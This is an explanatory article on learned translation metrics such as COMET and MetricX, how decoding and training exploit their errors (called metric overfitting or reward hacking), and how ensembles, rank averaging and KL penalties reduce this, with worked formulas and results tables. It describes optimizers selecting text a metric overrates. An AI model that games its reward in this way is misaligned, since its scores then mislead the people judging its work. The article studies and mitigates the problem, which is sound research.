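# Making learned metrics safer to optimize through ensembles, regularization and hardened training

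## Learned metrics as objectives and how exploitation is measured

A learned metric is a neural model that scores a generated text, usually after training on ratings that people gave to similar texts. The best-known examples come from machine translation, where researchers compare systems far more often than they can pay translators to judge the output. Older lexical metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, use formulas to score how many words or characters a translation shares with a human reference, so a good translation that uses different words scores badly. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) reported that neural metrics were consistently among those that agreed best with human judgement. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) still ranked trained neural models as the most successful kind.

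Once a metric tracks human judgement reasonably well, developers start to use it as an objective. A system can generate many translations and output the one with the highest score, or a training procedure can adjust the translation model until its outputs score higher. Scores then rise partly because the translations improve and partly because the optimizer also favours text that the metric overrates. The second effect is exploitation, which papers also call metric bias, metric overfitting or reward hacking. One group of safeguards changes the objective by combining several metrics, keeping outputs close to what the model would have generated anyway, searching less widely, training the metric on errors it used to miss, or discounting uncertain scores.

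### Inputs, outputs and errors

A learned metric for translation takes up to three texts: the source sentence, the translation, and a human reference translation. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses all three. An encoder turns each into a vector, and a small network maps products and differences of those vectors to a predicted human rating. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) uses only the reference and the translation, and first trains on about 6.5 million artificially altered sentence pairs, then on real ratings. The 2025 version of Google's MetricX family is the 12-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3, fine-tuned to predict an error score, so lower is better. xCOMET predicts which words of the translation are wrong and how badly, and uses those predictions in its overall score.

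All of these can be reference-based, meaning they compare the translation with a human one. Quality estimation (QE) scores the translation from the source alone. COMETKiwi is the QE member of the COMET family, while xCOMET and MetricX-25 each handle both modes in a single model. The distinction matters for optimization because a system translating a new sentence has no human reference.

Much of the training data comes from WMT, the annual machine translation conference, whose organizers collect human ratings of the competing systems. Some ratings are plain scores from 0 to 100, and others follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), under which professional translators mark each error and its severity. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) counts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A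 score of 1 is therefore equivalent to one minor error per sentence.

A model fitted to such ratings can give badly wrong scores to text unlike anything the raters saw. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed COMET empty strings in place of English–German translations, and the average score was 0.335, compared with 0.837 for a real system's output. The QE version gave the empty strings an average of 0.537, and for 8 of 550 German sentences it scored the empty string above the system's translation. When the researchers swapped Russian output for Ukrainian, COMET's score dropped only from 0.853 to 0.797. Developers have since worked on such gaps. MetricX-25 receives the names of the source and target languages as part of its input, and its training data, like xCOMET's, includes synthetic negatives, which are artificially damaged texts with low scores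 attached.

### Choosing an output by its score

A translation model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the source $x$ and the tokens so far. Greedy decoding appends the most probable token at every step and involves no metric:

$$y_t = \arg\max_{w} \; p(w \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Beam search is a refinement that keeps several partial translations alive and returns one with high overall probability.

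Metric-based decoding starts by sampling a set $H$ of $N$ complete outputs from the model, the candidates. QE reranking scores each against the source with a QE metric $q$ and outputs the best:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; q(x, h).$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a reference-based metric instead, and replaces the missing human reference with pseudo-references, a set $R$ of outputs sampled from the same model. The metric in this role is the utility $u$, and the decoder outputs the candidate with the highest average utility:

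$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} u(h, r).$$

Usually the same samples serve as both candidates and pseudo-references.

Suppose the source is the French "Il pleut des cordes" and the model samples three outputs: A, "It is pouring with rain"; B, "It's raining heavily"; C, "It is raining ropes". With invented utilities, each candidate scored against each pseudo-reference, MBR decoding fills in this table:

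| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

A wins because it is closest on average to the translations the model might have produced. But if the metric overrates the literal phrasing of C by 0.20 whenever it compares C with a different sentence, C's row becomes 0.80, 0.64 and 1.00, its average rises to 0.81, and the decoder outputs "It is raining ropes". The winning score is 0.01 higher, but the translation is worse. More pseudo-references would not have helped, because the error is tied to the candidate and recurs in every comparison with a different sentence. Averaging only reduces the random variation from which pseudo-references the model happened to sample.

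Freitag and colleagues listed three assumptions behind MBR decoding. The first is that the model's samples resemble what human translators would write. The second is that the metric works when the reference is a machine sample, possibly a poor one. The third is that people would also rate a candidate highly if it has high utility, even when utility is measured against real human references. Exploitation becomes possible when this third assumption fails.

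### The metric as a training reward

In training, the score changes the model's weights. A reinforcement learning procedure samples translations from the current model, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored above average. Preference optimization does something similar with pairs, making the higher-scoring translation of each pair more probable relative to the other. Either way the metric plays the part of a reward $r$, and the usual objective for a model $\pi$ is

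$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) \right] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model $\pi_0$, normally the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without a constraint like this, training can search more widely than decoding, which can only choose among $N$ samples from the original model. Training can make an output common even if the original model would almost never have sampled it. A QE reward can also be exploited through the choice of output language, because its input may not show which language the output should be in.

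### A selection model

A simple statistical model can be used to roughly estimate how much of a higher score reflects real quality. In this model, each candidate has a true quality $Q$, and the metric returns $S = Q + E$, where $E$ is the metric's error. $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the decoder chooses the candidate with the highest $S$ out of $N$ independent candidates.

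Write $m_N$ for the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The winner's expected score is then $m_N \cdot \mathrm{sd}(S)$, where $\mathrm{sd}(S) = \sqrt{\mathrm{var}(Q) + \mathrm{var}(E)}$. A candidate with score $s$ has expected quality $s \cdot \mathrm{var}(Q)/\mathrm{var}(S)$, which is ordinary regression to the mean. Put together,

$$\text{expected quality gain} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(Q)}{\mathrm{sd}(S)} \, m_N, \qquad \text{expected overstatement} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(E)}{\mathrm{sd}(S)} \, m_N.$$

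With both variances at 1 and $N = 128$, $m_N$ is about 2.6 and $\mathrm{sd}(S)$ about 1.41, so each quantity is about 1.8. The metric's gain is therefore roughly 3.7, half of which is error. The 50% is illustrative and is not an estimate for COMET or any other metric.

The formulas can be used to compare two safeguards. Cutting the search from 128 candidates to 8 lowers $m_N$ to about 1.4, which reduces both overstatement and real gain to 1.0. Keeping 128 candidates and halving the error variance reduces overstatement to about 1.1 and raises real gain to about 2.1. In this model, narrowing the search breadth (how many candidates there are and how widely the decoder samples them) reduces overstatement and real gain by the same proportion, whereas making the metric more accurate reduces overstatement without any loss of quality.

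The model is unrealistic in at least one respect, because its quality gain never falls as $N$ grows. Experiments with language models have found that it can. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and optimized against imperfect copies of it. The gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then stalled or declined. One plausible cause, which normal distributions leave out, is that a few outputs carry errors far larger than any real difference in quality, and a wide enough search will find them. Errors may also grow as outputs become more unusual, which would break the assumption that $E$ is independent of everything else.

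Later work has kept the Gaussian picture and asked where the real gain runs out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat responses as independent Gaussian draws and prove that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among responses, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model, and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, further optimization raises this ceiling no more, because the human data contain no more information to select on. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller proxies fitted the predicted shape closely ($R^2$ of 97% to 99%). They used chat responses, so the constants need not carry over to translation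 metrics, but the logarithm is discouraging: ten times the ratings buys only a fixed addition to the divergence worth spending.

### Three yardsticks

Nobody observes $Q$ directly. What researchers can observe is the optimized metric, other automatic metrics, and human ratings, and each of these can mislead.

A gain on the optimized metric is the easiest result to report but the least informative, because it mixes improvements in quality with errors in the metric. In 2021, Freitag and colleagues ran MBR decoding with BLEURT on samples from a weak translation model. BLEURT rose from 69.7 to 70.5, while scores from professional raters fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale of 0 to 6. The problem has persisted with newer models. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) report in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that a system at WMT 2024 that used COMET for MBR decoding came first on all language pairs in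 the automatic ranking, but not in the human ranking.

An off-target metric is one that plays no part in selecting or training the outputs. Let it return $S' = Q + E'$. If its error $E'$ is independent of $E$, selection on $S$ has no way to inflate $E'$, and the average rise in $S'$ is an honest estimate of the quality gain. If the two errors are correlated, the expected rise becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{var}(Q) + \mathrm{cov}(E, E')}{\mathrm{sd}(S)} \, m_N.$$

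With unit variances, 128 candidates and an error correlation of 0.5, the off-target metric shows a gain of 2.8 when the true gain is 1.8. Learned metrics have similar architectures and train on much the same WMT ratings, so we should expect some positive correlation between their errors.

Lexical metrics share less of that history, but they can penalize better translations. In the 2021 experiments with a stronger translation model, switching from beam search to MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered BLEU from 34.3 to 25.4 but improved the MQM error score from 2.03 to 1.66. A drop in BLEU may mean only that the output uses different words from the reference. The reference can also be poor. In the same study, one German–English human translation contained critical errors and got a worse MQM score than every machine output.

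Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give a more recent picture of how the metrics spread out. They ran MBR decoding over 256 English–German candidates with COMET as utility. COMET rose by 8.0 points over the baseline, COMETKiwi by 4.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by 0.5, and BLEU fell by 0.5. With BLEURT as utility the order changed: BLEURT gained 7.4, COMET only 2.0, and BLEU lost 1.4. The optimized metric comes out on top each time, which is what exploitation would produce. But the smaller rise in the other neural metrics could be real quality that BLEU misses or error that the neural metrics share, and automatic scores alone cannot settle which. (The points are not comparable across metrics either. One point of COMET and one of BLEU are different amounts of anything.)

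Human MQM ratings come closest to $Q$, but they are expensive, which keeps studies small. Juraska and colleagues could list only seven language pairs with MQM data from WMT. An average over a test set can hide a few disastrous outputs if many others are slightly better. Raters differ in how strict they are, and an error count probably captures little of the difference in quality between two correct translations. Comparisons between metrics and human ratings can also be biased. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that the standard WMT comparison favours adequacy, or faithfulness to the source's meaning, over fluency, and that metrics developed to do well in it share this bias.

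A reasonable study uses several measures of quality. For example, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with one quality estimation (QE) model and evaluates them with five other metrics, two of them lexical, and, for English–Japanese, with human raters.

### Metric interference on English–Chinese

Pombal and colleagues made the most direct study of what goes wrong when the yardstick and the objective are related. They call the problem metric interference: the same metric, or a similar one, both shapes a system's outputs and judges them. Their main test used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialized for translation, with 20 candidates per sentence from the WMT 2023 test set. These are their English–Chinese results for different ways of decoding:

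| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

When COMET was the utility, it gained 1.16 points and chrF lost 3.48. In ordinary comparisons between systems, a lead of more than one COMET point would mean that people favour the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, though Pombal and colleagues warn that this figure is likely too high here. Each of the two neural metrics fell slightly when the other was the utility, while MetricX improved under both. Both methods would therefore have seemed to work if judged only by MetricX, and to do harm if judged only by chrF.

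The system-level conflict between COMET and chrF in the table comes from a minority of sentences. As a control, the researchers compared greedy outputs of the 7-billion-parameter model with those of its 70-billion-parameter sibling, an improvement that did not involve optimizing a metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When the researchers compared COMET-based MBR decoding with greedy decoding, the metrics agreed on about 63% of sentences, and on roughly a third COMET rose but chrF did not. Even where chrF stayed level, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

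Evaluating with a related metric reduced the distortion but did not remove it. When BLEURT was the utility, COMET's scores still rose relative to chrF's, though by less than when COMET was the utility. BLEURT and COMET have a sentence-level correlation of about 0.75 on this data. COMET's scores were distorted in a similar way relative to human ratings from WMT 2024, so the effect is hard to attribute entirely to chrF penalizing unfamiliar wording.

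These effects are strongest for English–Chinese. For the other three language pairs in the study, all the neural metrics agreed with one another, and on English–German chrF fell by only 1.25 points, from 68.19 to 66.94, while COMET rose by 1.31. When the researchers used metrics to filter a model's training data instead of choosing its outputs, the bias toward the chosen metric was milder, and most metrics, including lexical ones, improved over random data. Language models used as judges were no safer. On Chinese–English, MBR decoding with the judge model Prometheus 2 raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered both COMET and chrF.

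MINTADJUST corrects for metric interference by predicting the interfering metric's score from other metrics' scores. It learns to do this on translations that the interfering metric did not influence, then substitutes the prediction for the real score on those it did. On WMT 2024 data, it agreed with human system rankings slightly better than COMET when the competing systems were strong (0.685 against 0.678) and equally well across all systems (both 0.828). It improves the evaluation but leaves the exploited outputs unchanged, so it does not prevent exploitation.

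### What a safeguard can cost

Computation is the easiest overhead to measure. For $N$ samples per source sentence, QE reranking takes $N$ metric calls, and MBR decoding takes $N^2$ when the same samples serve as both candidates and references. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence, which required a million BLEURT calls for each one, and they called this impractical at scale. Each metric added to the utility requires its own additional calls.

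Lost real gains are harder to detect. A decoder that always returns the greedy output doesn't exploit any metric, but it doesn't improve anything either. A fall in exploitation is therefore weak evidence of progress unless human ratings or a trustworthy off-target metric are measured over the same change.

A safeguard that alters the metric can also make it less accurate on ordinary text, the undamaged translations from real systems that make up nearly everything it will score. Researchers measure accuracy as agreement with human ratings, for instance the share of translation pairs that the metric and the raters rank in the same order. The margins between metrics are small. On English–German, MetricX-25 reached 55.5% on a version of that measure adjusted for ties, against 53.2% for its predecessor, so a safeguard that lowered accuracy by two points would erase most of that gain.

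## Averaging several metrics in minimum Bayes risk decoding

In the selection model, a smaller error variance both reduces overstatement and raises real quality. Scoring every candidate with several existing metrics and averaging the results can reduce this variance without training anything new. A candidate that one metric badly overrates will often get an ordinary score from the others, so it is less likely to be selected.

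### The error of an average

Suppose $K$ metrics each return the true quality $Q$ plus an error, all the errors have variance $v$, and any two of them have correlation $r$. The average of the errors contains $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances, all divided by $K^2$:

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar{E}) = \frac{Kv + K(K-1)\,rv}{K^2} = v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right).$$

Averaging four metrics with $v = 1$ and $r = 0.5$ reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.625. For 128 candidates, this raises the expected quality gain from about 1.8 to about 2.0 and lowers the overstatement from about 1.8 to about 1.3.

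Only the part $(1-r)/K$ shrinks as metrics are added. The part $r$ is error that the metrics have in common, and no amount of averaging removes it. The correlation therefore matters much more than the number of metrics:

| Error correlation | Quality gain, 4 metrics | Overstatement, 4 metrics | Quality gain, unlimited metrics | Overstatement, unlimited metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
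| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Metrics with similar training data are likely to be near the bottom of this table. If the systems at WMT rarely made a certain kind of mistake, or the raters tended to overlook it, every metric trained on those ratings has the same weakness, and a candidate with that mistake gets a high score from all of them.

The formula also assumes that the metrics are equally good. If two metrics have independent errors with variances 1 and $s^2$, their average has error variance $(1 + s^2)/4$, which exceeds 1 when $s^2 > 3$. The equal-weight average is then worse than the better metric alone, even though the errors are uncorrelated.

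### Why ranks, and which ranks

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tried this on translation with up to 17 metrics, though no single language pair used all of them. Their basic procedure has four steps:

1. Sample 128 candidates from the translation model.
2. Score each candidate with every metric, using the average utility for the reference-based ones.
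3. Within each metric, sort the candidates and number them from 0 (best) to 127 (worst).
4. Combine each candidate's ranks into one number and output the candidate with the smallest.

The third step is there because metrics use different scales. MetricX's error scores can differ by more than 1 between candidates, whereas COMET scores often differ only in the second decimal place. Here is an invented example with four candidates:

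| Candidate | Error score | COMET | COMET minus error score | Ranks | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0, 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.88 | −0.52 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.86 | −1.14 | 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| D | 3.0 | 0.84 | −2.16 | 3, 2 | 2.5 |

Combining the raw scores selects A, which has by far the worst COMET score of the four candidates. The combined scores put the candidates in the same order as the error scores alone, because the error scores vary over a range of 2.0 and the COMET scores over a range of 0.18. Combining ranks instead gives the two metrics equal weight and selects B.

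Ranks also limit how much damage one metric can do, because even an absurdly high score can't rank better than 0. But ranks discard the size of each difference. B leads C by 0.02 on COMET, and D leads A by 0.14, but both gaps count as one place. Among 128 samples from a good translation model, many candidates are nearly identical, so a trivial difference in score can move a candidate a dozen places.

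Kovacs and colleagues compared four rules for the last step: the average rank, the median rank, the maximum (worst) rank and the 75th-percentile rank. They can disagree. Take three candidates out of 128, with invented ranks from five metrics:

| Candidate | Ranks | Average | Median | 75th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 2, 40, 90 | 26.4 | **2** | 40 | 90 |
| Q | 8, 9, 10, 11, 60 | **19.6** | 10 | **11** | 60 |
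| R | 15, 18, 20, 22, 25 | 20.0 | 20 | 22 | **25** |

The median selects P, which three metrics rank near the top, and ignores how bad the other two ranks are. The maximum selects R because one bad rank is enough to rule out a candidate. Worst-case ensembles of reward models apply the same principle in training. The 75th percentile ignores one bad rank out of five but not two. The average uses every rank, so Q's rank of 60 counts against it without ruling it out.

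The choice of rule made little difference in automatic scores. For an ensemble of ten metrics, MetricX's error score was 1.09 with the average, 1.11 with the maximum, 1.13 with the 75th percentile and 1.28 with the median, compared with 1.58 for greedy decoding. The median had the highest chrF, 57.9. Four of the ten metrics were lexical and a fifth, YiSi, tended to agree with them, so a candidate that did well on those five was already close to a good median. Human raters saw only the average-rank versions, so there is no human evidence about which rule is best.

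A fifth method works in two stages. The first stage scores all the candidates with one QE metric, or ranks them with several, and keeps only the best 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. MBR decoding with one or more reference-based metrics then chooses among these. The first stage mainly saves computation, but it also adds a metric that uses the source.

### The human evaluation

The researchers generated translations with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 2023 Google language model, using five example translations in each prompt. For each source sentence, they drew 128 outputs by epsilon sampling, which picks each token at random after discarding those below a small probability threshold. They chose the ensembles using development data and computed automatic scores on 14 language pairs, ten from the multilingual benchmark FLORES-200 and four from WMT 2023.

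For six of those pairs (English into German, Swahili, Hausa, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese into English), they also paid for MQM annotation of 400 source segments each. The same rater scored all the competing translations of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters don't affect the comparison between systems. But each translation has only one rating, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

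The overall MQM error scores, where lower is better, and their three components were:

| Decoding | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Ten-metric ensemble | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
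| Five-metric ensemble | 1.28 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Two-step, MetricX only | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Two-step, mixed metrics | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The ten-metric ensemble, which the paper labels rankAvg:noNC, contains metrics whose licences permit commercial use: MetricX, MetricX-QE, CometKiwi22, COMET22, BLEURT, YiSi and the lexical metrics chrF, chrF++, BLEU and TER. The five-metric ensemble drops the lexical metrics and CometKiwi22. Both two-step methods keep the 32 best candidates according to MetricX-QE. The MetricX-only version then runs MBR decoding with MetricX, and the mixed version with MetricX, COMET22, BLEURT and YiSi. (For African and Indian languages, the ensembles other than the MetricX-only version also include regional members of the COMET family.)

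Decoding with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. Overall, MetricX-QE did significantly worse than greedy decoding, and MetricX was not significantly different. Raters found MetricX significantly worse than greedy decoding for Chinese–English, and MetricX-QE significantly worse for English–Malayalam. The ten-metric, five-metric and mixed two-step ensembles all beat greedy decoding with $p < 0.001$.

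The two-step results are the cleanest evidence that variety among the metrics is responsible for the improvement. On most language pairs, both versions use the same filter and keep the same 32 candidates. Adding three other metrics to MetricX in the second stage lowers the error score from 1.53 to 1.27. The MetricX-only version is also an ensemble, but its two metrics are closely related, and it did no better than greedy decoding. The variance formula predicts little benefit from averaging when the correlation is near 1.

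The ten-metric ensemble's total error score is 0.32 lower than that of MetricX alone, and 0.28 of that difference comes from accuracy errors, such as mistranslations and omissions. Compared with greedy decoding, the ensemble reduces accuracy errors by 0.10 and "other" errors, meaning style, terminology and local conventions, by 0.15. MetricX alone also reduced style errors compared with greedy decoding (from 0.43 to 0.30), but its accuracy errors increased by more than that.

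These results conflict with older ones, such as the 2021 experiment in which MBR decoding with BLEURT improved the MQM score. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from changes in the translation models. Older systems produced awkward phrasing that a metric could help fix, whereas Gemini's greedy outputs already had few fluency errors and scored better overall than the human references. The harm from metric errors would then outweigh the small remaining gains in fluency. Part of the harm may arise because MetricX compares candidates only with pseudo-references, so a fluent mistranslation common to many samples looks well supported. If this account is right, single-metric decoding should become less worthwhile as translation models improve, but this could not be tested because the study used only one model.

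The researchers also considered whether unfamiliar text was to blame, since WMT 2023 includes speech transcripts and social media posts that were rare in the metrics' training data, but the results by domain did not fit that explanation. On English–German, MBR decoding with MetricX had a slightly lower error score than greedy decoding on speech, Mastodon posts and user reviews. It was much worse on news (3.47 against 1.95 for greedy decoding), a familiar domain for translation metrics.

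### What an off-target metric would have shown

The study also gives a direct test of the usual advice to evaluate with an off-target metric. XCOMET-XXL, the largest xCOMET model, is off-target for all four rows below, which show English–Swahili:

| Decoding | XCOMET-XXL | chrF | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83.7 | 65.0 | 1.03 |
| MBR with MetricX | 88.9 | 58.1 | 1.08 |
| QE reranking with AfriCOMET-QE | 85.1 | 57.6 | 1.44 |
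| Ten-metric ensemble | 88.0 | 64.8 | 0.75 |

XCOMET-XXL scores MetricX decoding slightly higher than the ensemble, although the raters found about 40% more error in the MetricX output. It also scores decoding with AfriCOMET-QE, a QE metric for African languages, higher than greedy decoding, although the raters found the result significantly worse. Pombal and colleagues reported in 2025, with a different translation model, that optimizing one metric similarly inflated the scores of related metrics.

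chrF looks more trustworthy in this table, but the mixed two-step ensemble shows why it can't settle the matter. Averaged over the 14 pairs, that ensemble lowered chrF from 57.2 to 55.1 and BLEU from 26.4 to 22.9, and raters still preferred it clearly to greedy decoding on the six pairs they judged.

### Where ensembles did not win

The pooled result hides a good deal of variation between language pairs:

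| Language pair | Greedy | MetricX | Ten-metric | Five-metric | Two-step, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.83 | 1.69 |
| Chinese–English | 2.56 | 3.15 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| English–Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English–Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.39 |

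All three ensembles have lower error scores than greedy decoding on every pair. On Chinese–English, the margins are tiny, and the human reference (2.42) scored better than all three. On English–Hindi, MetricX alone did as well as the best ensemble. The ten-metric ensemble's advantage over greedy was statistically significant on only two individual pairs, Swahili and Malayalam, so the strong overall result depends on pooling the pairs. Kovacs and colleagues describe this ensemble as the best on every pair except English–Hindi, but in their table other ensembles also have the lowest error scores on German, Malayalam and Chinese–English.

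Adding more metrics did not reliably help. Raters judged an ensemble of all 14 general-purpose metrics on two language pairs. It scored 2.43 on Chinese–English, the best (lowest) score of any automatic method, but 2.07 on English–German, worse than the ten-metric ensemble and level with COMET22 alone. The added metrics included XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL, which had the worst English–German scores in the study when used alone, 2.74 and 2.96.

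English–Igbo shows the same problem more severely, though only in automatic scores. Selecting with XCOMET-XL raised MetricX's error score from 3.73 to 6.81 and lowered AfriCOMET, a metric built for African languages, from 68.9 to 62.6. COMET-family metrics other than the African versions seem nearly useless for Igbo. Kovacs and colleagues weighted metrics equally in every ensemble they tried, so the all-metric ensemble gave these metrics as much weight as the others. It scored worse than the ten-metric ensemble on both MetricX (3.05 against 2.74) and AfriCOMET (72.4 against 73.1). Both ensembles include MetricX and AfriCOMET, but these two make up a larger share of the smaller ensemble, which may explain some of the gap. Checking each metric on the target language before adding it to an ensemble would be a sensible precaution.

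The lexical metrics made no detectable difference to human ratings. The ten-metric ensemble scored 1.27 and the five-metric ensemble 1.28, and each had the lower error score on three of the six pairs. The two ensembles also differ in CometKiwi22, which slightly confounds the comparison. In principle, lexical metrics should make different errors from neural metrics, which lowers $r$, but they are also much noisier, which raises $v$, and the two effects may roughly cancel. The lexical metrics did change the wording; chrF was 57.4 with them and 56.1 without. The comparison tested them only as separate metrics in the ensemble, so lexical features might still help inside a neural metric.

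Correlations with the raters' scores also suggest that adding closely related metrics helps little. On Chinese–English, XCOMET-XL scored against pseudo-references had a Kendall correlation (a measure of agreement in ordering) of 0.336 with MQM. Averaging it with XCOMET-XXL and COMET22 raised this only to 0.348, and on English–Hausa the average had a lower correlation than XCOMET-XL alone (0.129 against 0.137). These figures cover only translations that some decoding method had already selected, so they only roughly indicate how the metrics would perform on all 128 candidates.

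### "Not yet shipped"

One of the Chinese–English segments shows how averaging prevents a serious error. In the preceding sentence, the writer phones a seller to ask whether an order has shipped. The source then reads 卖家说还没，下午才能发, roughly "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." The greedy translation is nearly word for word, and the rater marked only a minor fluency error in it.

MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The translation reads well but adds a reason for the delay that isn't in the source, and the rater gave it 10 points for accuracy errors. Scored against the human reference, it still did better than the greedy translation on both metrics. Its MetricX error score was 0.259, compared with 0.659 for the greedy translation, and its XCOMET-XXL score was 1.000, compared with 0.999.

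The same sentence scored lower than the greedy one on other metrics. On CometKiwi23-XXL it scored 0.70 and the greedy sentence 0.83, and on COMET22 the scores were 0.68 and 0.74. In an ensemble, those lower ranks count against it. The ten-metric ensemble selected "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon", which had two points of fluency errors and no accuracy errors.

The ensemble did not select the best candidate, however. MetricX-QE and CometKiwi23-XXL, each used alone, selected translations in which the rater found no errors, and even the greedy output scored one point better than the ensemble's choice. In this example, averaging avoided the worst outcome but selected a slightly clumsy sentence.

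The example also shows how noisy a single rating can be. The same rater gave no error points to CometKiwi23-XXL's choice, in which the order "was not ready yet", but gave 5 error points for accuracy to the MetricX-only two-step method's choice, in which it "is not yet ready".

### Bias and diversity

Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, put MBR decoding into the general theory of ensembles. Let $\hat{u}_i$ be the human rating of candidate $i$, $u_i^j$ its utility against pseudo-reference $j$, and $\bar{u}_i$ the average of those utilities, which is what MBR decoding maximizes. The squared error of the average, taken over all candidates, splits in two:

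$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\left[(\hat{u}_i - \bar{u}_i)^2\right]}_{\text{error of the average}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\mathbb{E}_j\left[(\hat{u}_i - u_i^j)^2\right]}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\mathbb{E}_j\left[(\bar{u}_i - u_i^j)^2\right]}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

"Bias" here means the average squared error of the individual scores, not bias in the usual statistical sense. "Diversity" is how widely those scores spread around their own average. Suppose a candidate should score 0.80 but three comparisons give it 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. The individual squared errors average 0.0142, and the spread around the mean of 0.85 is 0.0117. The difference is 0.0025, which equals the squared error of the mean. Averaging cancels most of the error because some scores are too low and others too high.

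It is tempting to conclude that more diversity is always better, but the two terms are linked. If every individual score were correct, all the scores for a candidate would be equal and the diversity would be zero. Away from that limit, Kamigaito and colleagues write both terms using a common quantity $\Omega$, which contains the average variance of the scores:

$$\text{bias} = \overline{\mathrm{bias}}^2 + \Omega, \qquad \text{diversity} = \Omega - \left[\frac{1}{n}\,\overline{\mathrm{var}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\overline{\mathrm{cov}}\right],$$

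where $n$ is the number of scores per candidate and $\overline{\mathrm{bias}}$ is the average gap between the scores and the human ratings. Simply making the scores noisier raises $\Omega$ in both places and gains nothing. The bracket is the part that can improve, and it has the same form as the ensemble formula, since putting in $v$ for the variance and $rv$ for the covariance gives $v(r + (1-r)/n)$ again. The difference is that Kamigaito and colleagues apply it to the scores themselves and not to their errors.

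The decomposition holds wherever the diversity comes from, but the source matters a lot for exploitation. When the same error recurs in every comparison, as with the literal "ropes" translation, a different metric can offset it but more varied pseudo-references cannot.

This led Kamigaito and colleagues to metric-augmented MBR decoding, which averages over a set $\Theta$ of metric versions as well as over pseudo-references:

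$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{|R|\,|\Theta|} \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{r \in R} u_\theta(h, r).$$

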